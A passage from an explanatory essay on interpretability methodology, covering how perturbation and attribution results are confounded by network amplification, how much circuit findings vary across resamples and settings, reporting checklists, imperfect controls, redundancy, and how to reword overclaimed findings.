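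Random weights are a weaker control for instability because training can change how strongly a network amplifies small differences, as it did in Farid's measurements of the Pythia models. A trained network that is less stable than its random copies could respond more strongly than all of them for that reason alone. The researcher could instead adjust the random networks' gain until small differences grow as fast as they do in the trained network on the same inputs. *Dead Salmons* lists several alternatives to full randomisation, including shuffled labels and partly trained networks, but none that matches amplification.

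### How much findings vary

Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, measured how much findings change with the data and settings. They searched GPT-2 small and two versions of Llama 3.2 for circuits, small sets of connections that account for a particular behaviour. When they patched each connection in GPT-2 small separately for every prompt, the standard deviation of a connection's effect was often about half the average effect. With a common gradient-based shortcut, the standard deviation often exceeded the average.

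They then drew 100 new sets of prompts by resampling the original set with replacement, and repeated the search on each. To compare two circuits, they divided the number of connections the circuits shared by the number that appeared in either. The average score across all models and tasks was 0.56, which is what two circuits of 25 connections would score if they had 18 in common (18/32).

Changing the settings could have a larger effect. In one task, a model had to complete a year so that it was later than the one in the prompt. For the instruction-tuned Llama model, one group of settings gave a circuit of 28 connections and another gave a circuit of 10. The two circuits shared only three connections, yet each reproduced the full model's answer on about 80% of prompts. Méloux and colleagues also found different circuits in GPT-2 small when they changed the strength of the perturbation, which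 was noise added to the word embeddings.

This variation could arise without chaos if a few connections near the cut-off enter or leave the circuit with each new sample. Whatever the cause, one search on one set of prompts cannot support a claim about "the" circuit. Méloux and colleagues tentatively suggest calling a circuit stable only if the average overlap is at least 0.8 over 100 or more resamples.

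### What to report

Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, propose a ten-item checklist for attribution studies. These items matter most for perturbation studies:

- which output the scores explain, such as a logit, a probability or the loss
- what counts as one feature, and whether the scores keep their signs
- the baseline, and what takes the place of an absent feature
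- the number of samples, the random seeds and the uncertainty
- the result of at least one randomisation check, one measure of faithfulness and one of stability
- known failures of the method that could apply in this case

The checklist does not cover amplification, so a study of a deep or recurrent network should also report the size and location of the perturbation, and the amplification factor from there to the output on normal inputs. It should also report the effect of the control perturbations and the change in task performance after replacement.

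Lin and Liu (2026), in *Position*, add that authors should list the assumptions behind a causal claim, stress-test at least one and explain how the conclusion would change if it failed. In two audits, of 10 and 30 papers, they found no section devoted to such assumptions. In the invented example above, an author could follow this advice simply by giving the corrected scores for both exponents, 0.08 and 0.1.

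### When amplification is the computation

Dividing by amplification can hide real use, because a classifier has to turn small differences between inputs into large differences between outputs somewhere. In *Finite-time Lyapunov exponents of deep neural networks*, Storm, Linander and colleagues (2023) found the ridges of high exponents along class borders (section 2). In their digit classifier, the exponent rose and then fell as they gradually altered an image of a 9 until the network classified it as a 4. *Tracking Finite-Time Lyapunov Exponents to Robustify Neural ODEs* (2026) describes similar ridges in continuous-time networks.

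However, high amplification does not always mark a boundary. In Storm and colleagues' very wide networks, the ridges disappeared although the networks still classified well. *Dynamics to decision* (Panahi, Nazerian and Pezeshki, 2026) derives the case of two equally common classes whose inputs follow normal distributions of the same width. The ideal network assigns one class the probability 1/(1 + exp(−αr)), where r is the distance from the boundary and α is larger when the classes overlap less. With α = 4, this probability changes at a rate of 1 at the boundary but only 0.07 one unit away. If the network is trained with the usual cross-entropy loss, its logit is αr, which changes at a rate of 4 both at the boundary and everywhere else. With three or more classes, sensitivity can even have a local minimum at the boundary.

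Researchers can answer part of the objection by dividing a perturbation's effect by the growth of typical matched perturbations instead of growth in the most amplified direction. In Storm and colleagues' deep, narrow networks, differences grew across the boundary and shrank in the other direction. A change that pushed an input towards the boundary would therefore still stand out from its controls.

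That does not help with a recurrent network that decides by letting a slight early preference grow until one option wins. The preference may grow at the rate of the largest exponent, in which case the cue that started it gets a corrected score of about 1.0, as noise would. Only replacing the cue can distinguish it from noise. A low corrected score should therefore never count as evidence that a network does not use an input.

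### Imperfect controls, unnatural inputs and redundancy

No control perturbation is neutral, as the dispute over random directions in section 6 showed. Eftekharizadeh gave all directions the same length, but erasing a direction removes however much of the activation lies along it, which varies. In Llama-3.2-3B, the random directions removed about 1.9 times as much as the cue direction did. In a smaller model, Llama-3.2-1B, replacing the activation's component along the cue direction passed the test, but these edits were about three times as large as one control's and twelve times as large as the other's. The cue direction may have had more effect only because its edits were larger. Using several controls with different flaws, and reporting the size of each edit, narrows down the explanations but cannot exclude them all, so the claim should name the ones that the controls did exclude.

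Fisher and colleagues' conditional measure (section 1) reduces the risk of unnatural inputs by drawing the replacement value from cases with similar values for the other inputs. If the data contain too few such cases, a generative model can supply them, but the researcher then has to check that model too. Neither approach works when the other inputs determine the one being replaced. For example, if every record in a dataset gives a length in both metres and feet, changing only one of them makes the record unnatural. A researcher can test whether the network relies on the pair, but can't use natural inputs to find out which of the two it relies on.

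Redundancy is harder to deal with. In the circuit from section 6 that needs only one of A and B to be clean, patching A in both directions at least shows what A can do. But if a network had three copies of the same signal and its output followed the majority, changing a single copy would never affect the output on a normal input. All three copies would look irrelevant in every single-site test, even though the network relies on them completely.

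Testing components in groups solves this only if the researcher can guess which ones duplicate each other. The 144 attention heads of GPT-2 small form 10,296 pairs and 487,344 groups of three, and the duplicates may come in larger groups. So a single-site test that finds no effect shows at most that the network does not rely on that site alone.

### Three overclaims, reworded

Joshi and colleagues compared the wording of 186 claims from 50 interpretability papers with the evidence behind them. They found that readers could take about half of the claims to mean more than the evidence supported, often because of a verb such as "encodes" or a phrase such as "the circuit". They attribute this to the field's unsettled vocabulary, not to unreliable findings. If so, better wording would fix much of the problem.

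For the invented 50-step network, the measurements support this statement: "The output depends on both inputs. Its response to the earlier input is about what would be expected from the network's instability, and its response to the later input is about three times what would be expected. We have not tested whether the task requires either input." It would be easy to write instead that "the network relies mainly on the earlier input, which has 18 times the effect of the later one," but the measurements do not support that claim.

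Another mistake is to read an attribution score as the effect of increasing the input further, as in "Raising this input by one unit would raise the output by 0.99." Sarpong and Commey have seen this mistake in published papers. They give the function 1 − exp(−5x) as an example of saturation. At x = 1, with a baseline of 0, Integrated Gradients gives x a score of 0.993, but raising x from 1 to 2 adds less than 0.007 to the output. An accurate version would be "The output is 0.993 higher than at the baseline of 0, and Integrated Gradients attributes all of that difference to this input."

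Méloux and colleagues' results on the two Llama circuits justify only this wording: "With one group of settings, the search found 28 connections that reproduce the model's answer on 81% of prompts. With other settings, it found 10 connections that do so on 80%, and only three of those 10 are among the 28." The results do not justify what a researcher with the larger circuit might write, that "these 28 connections are the circuit that the model uses to compare years."
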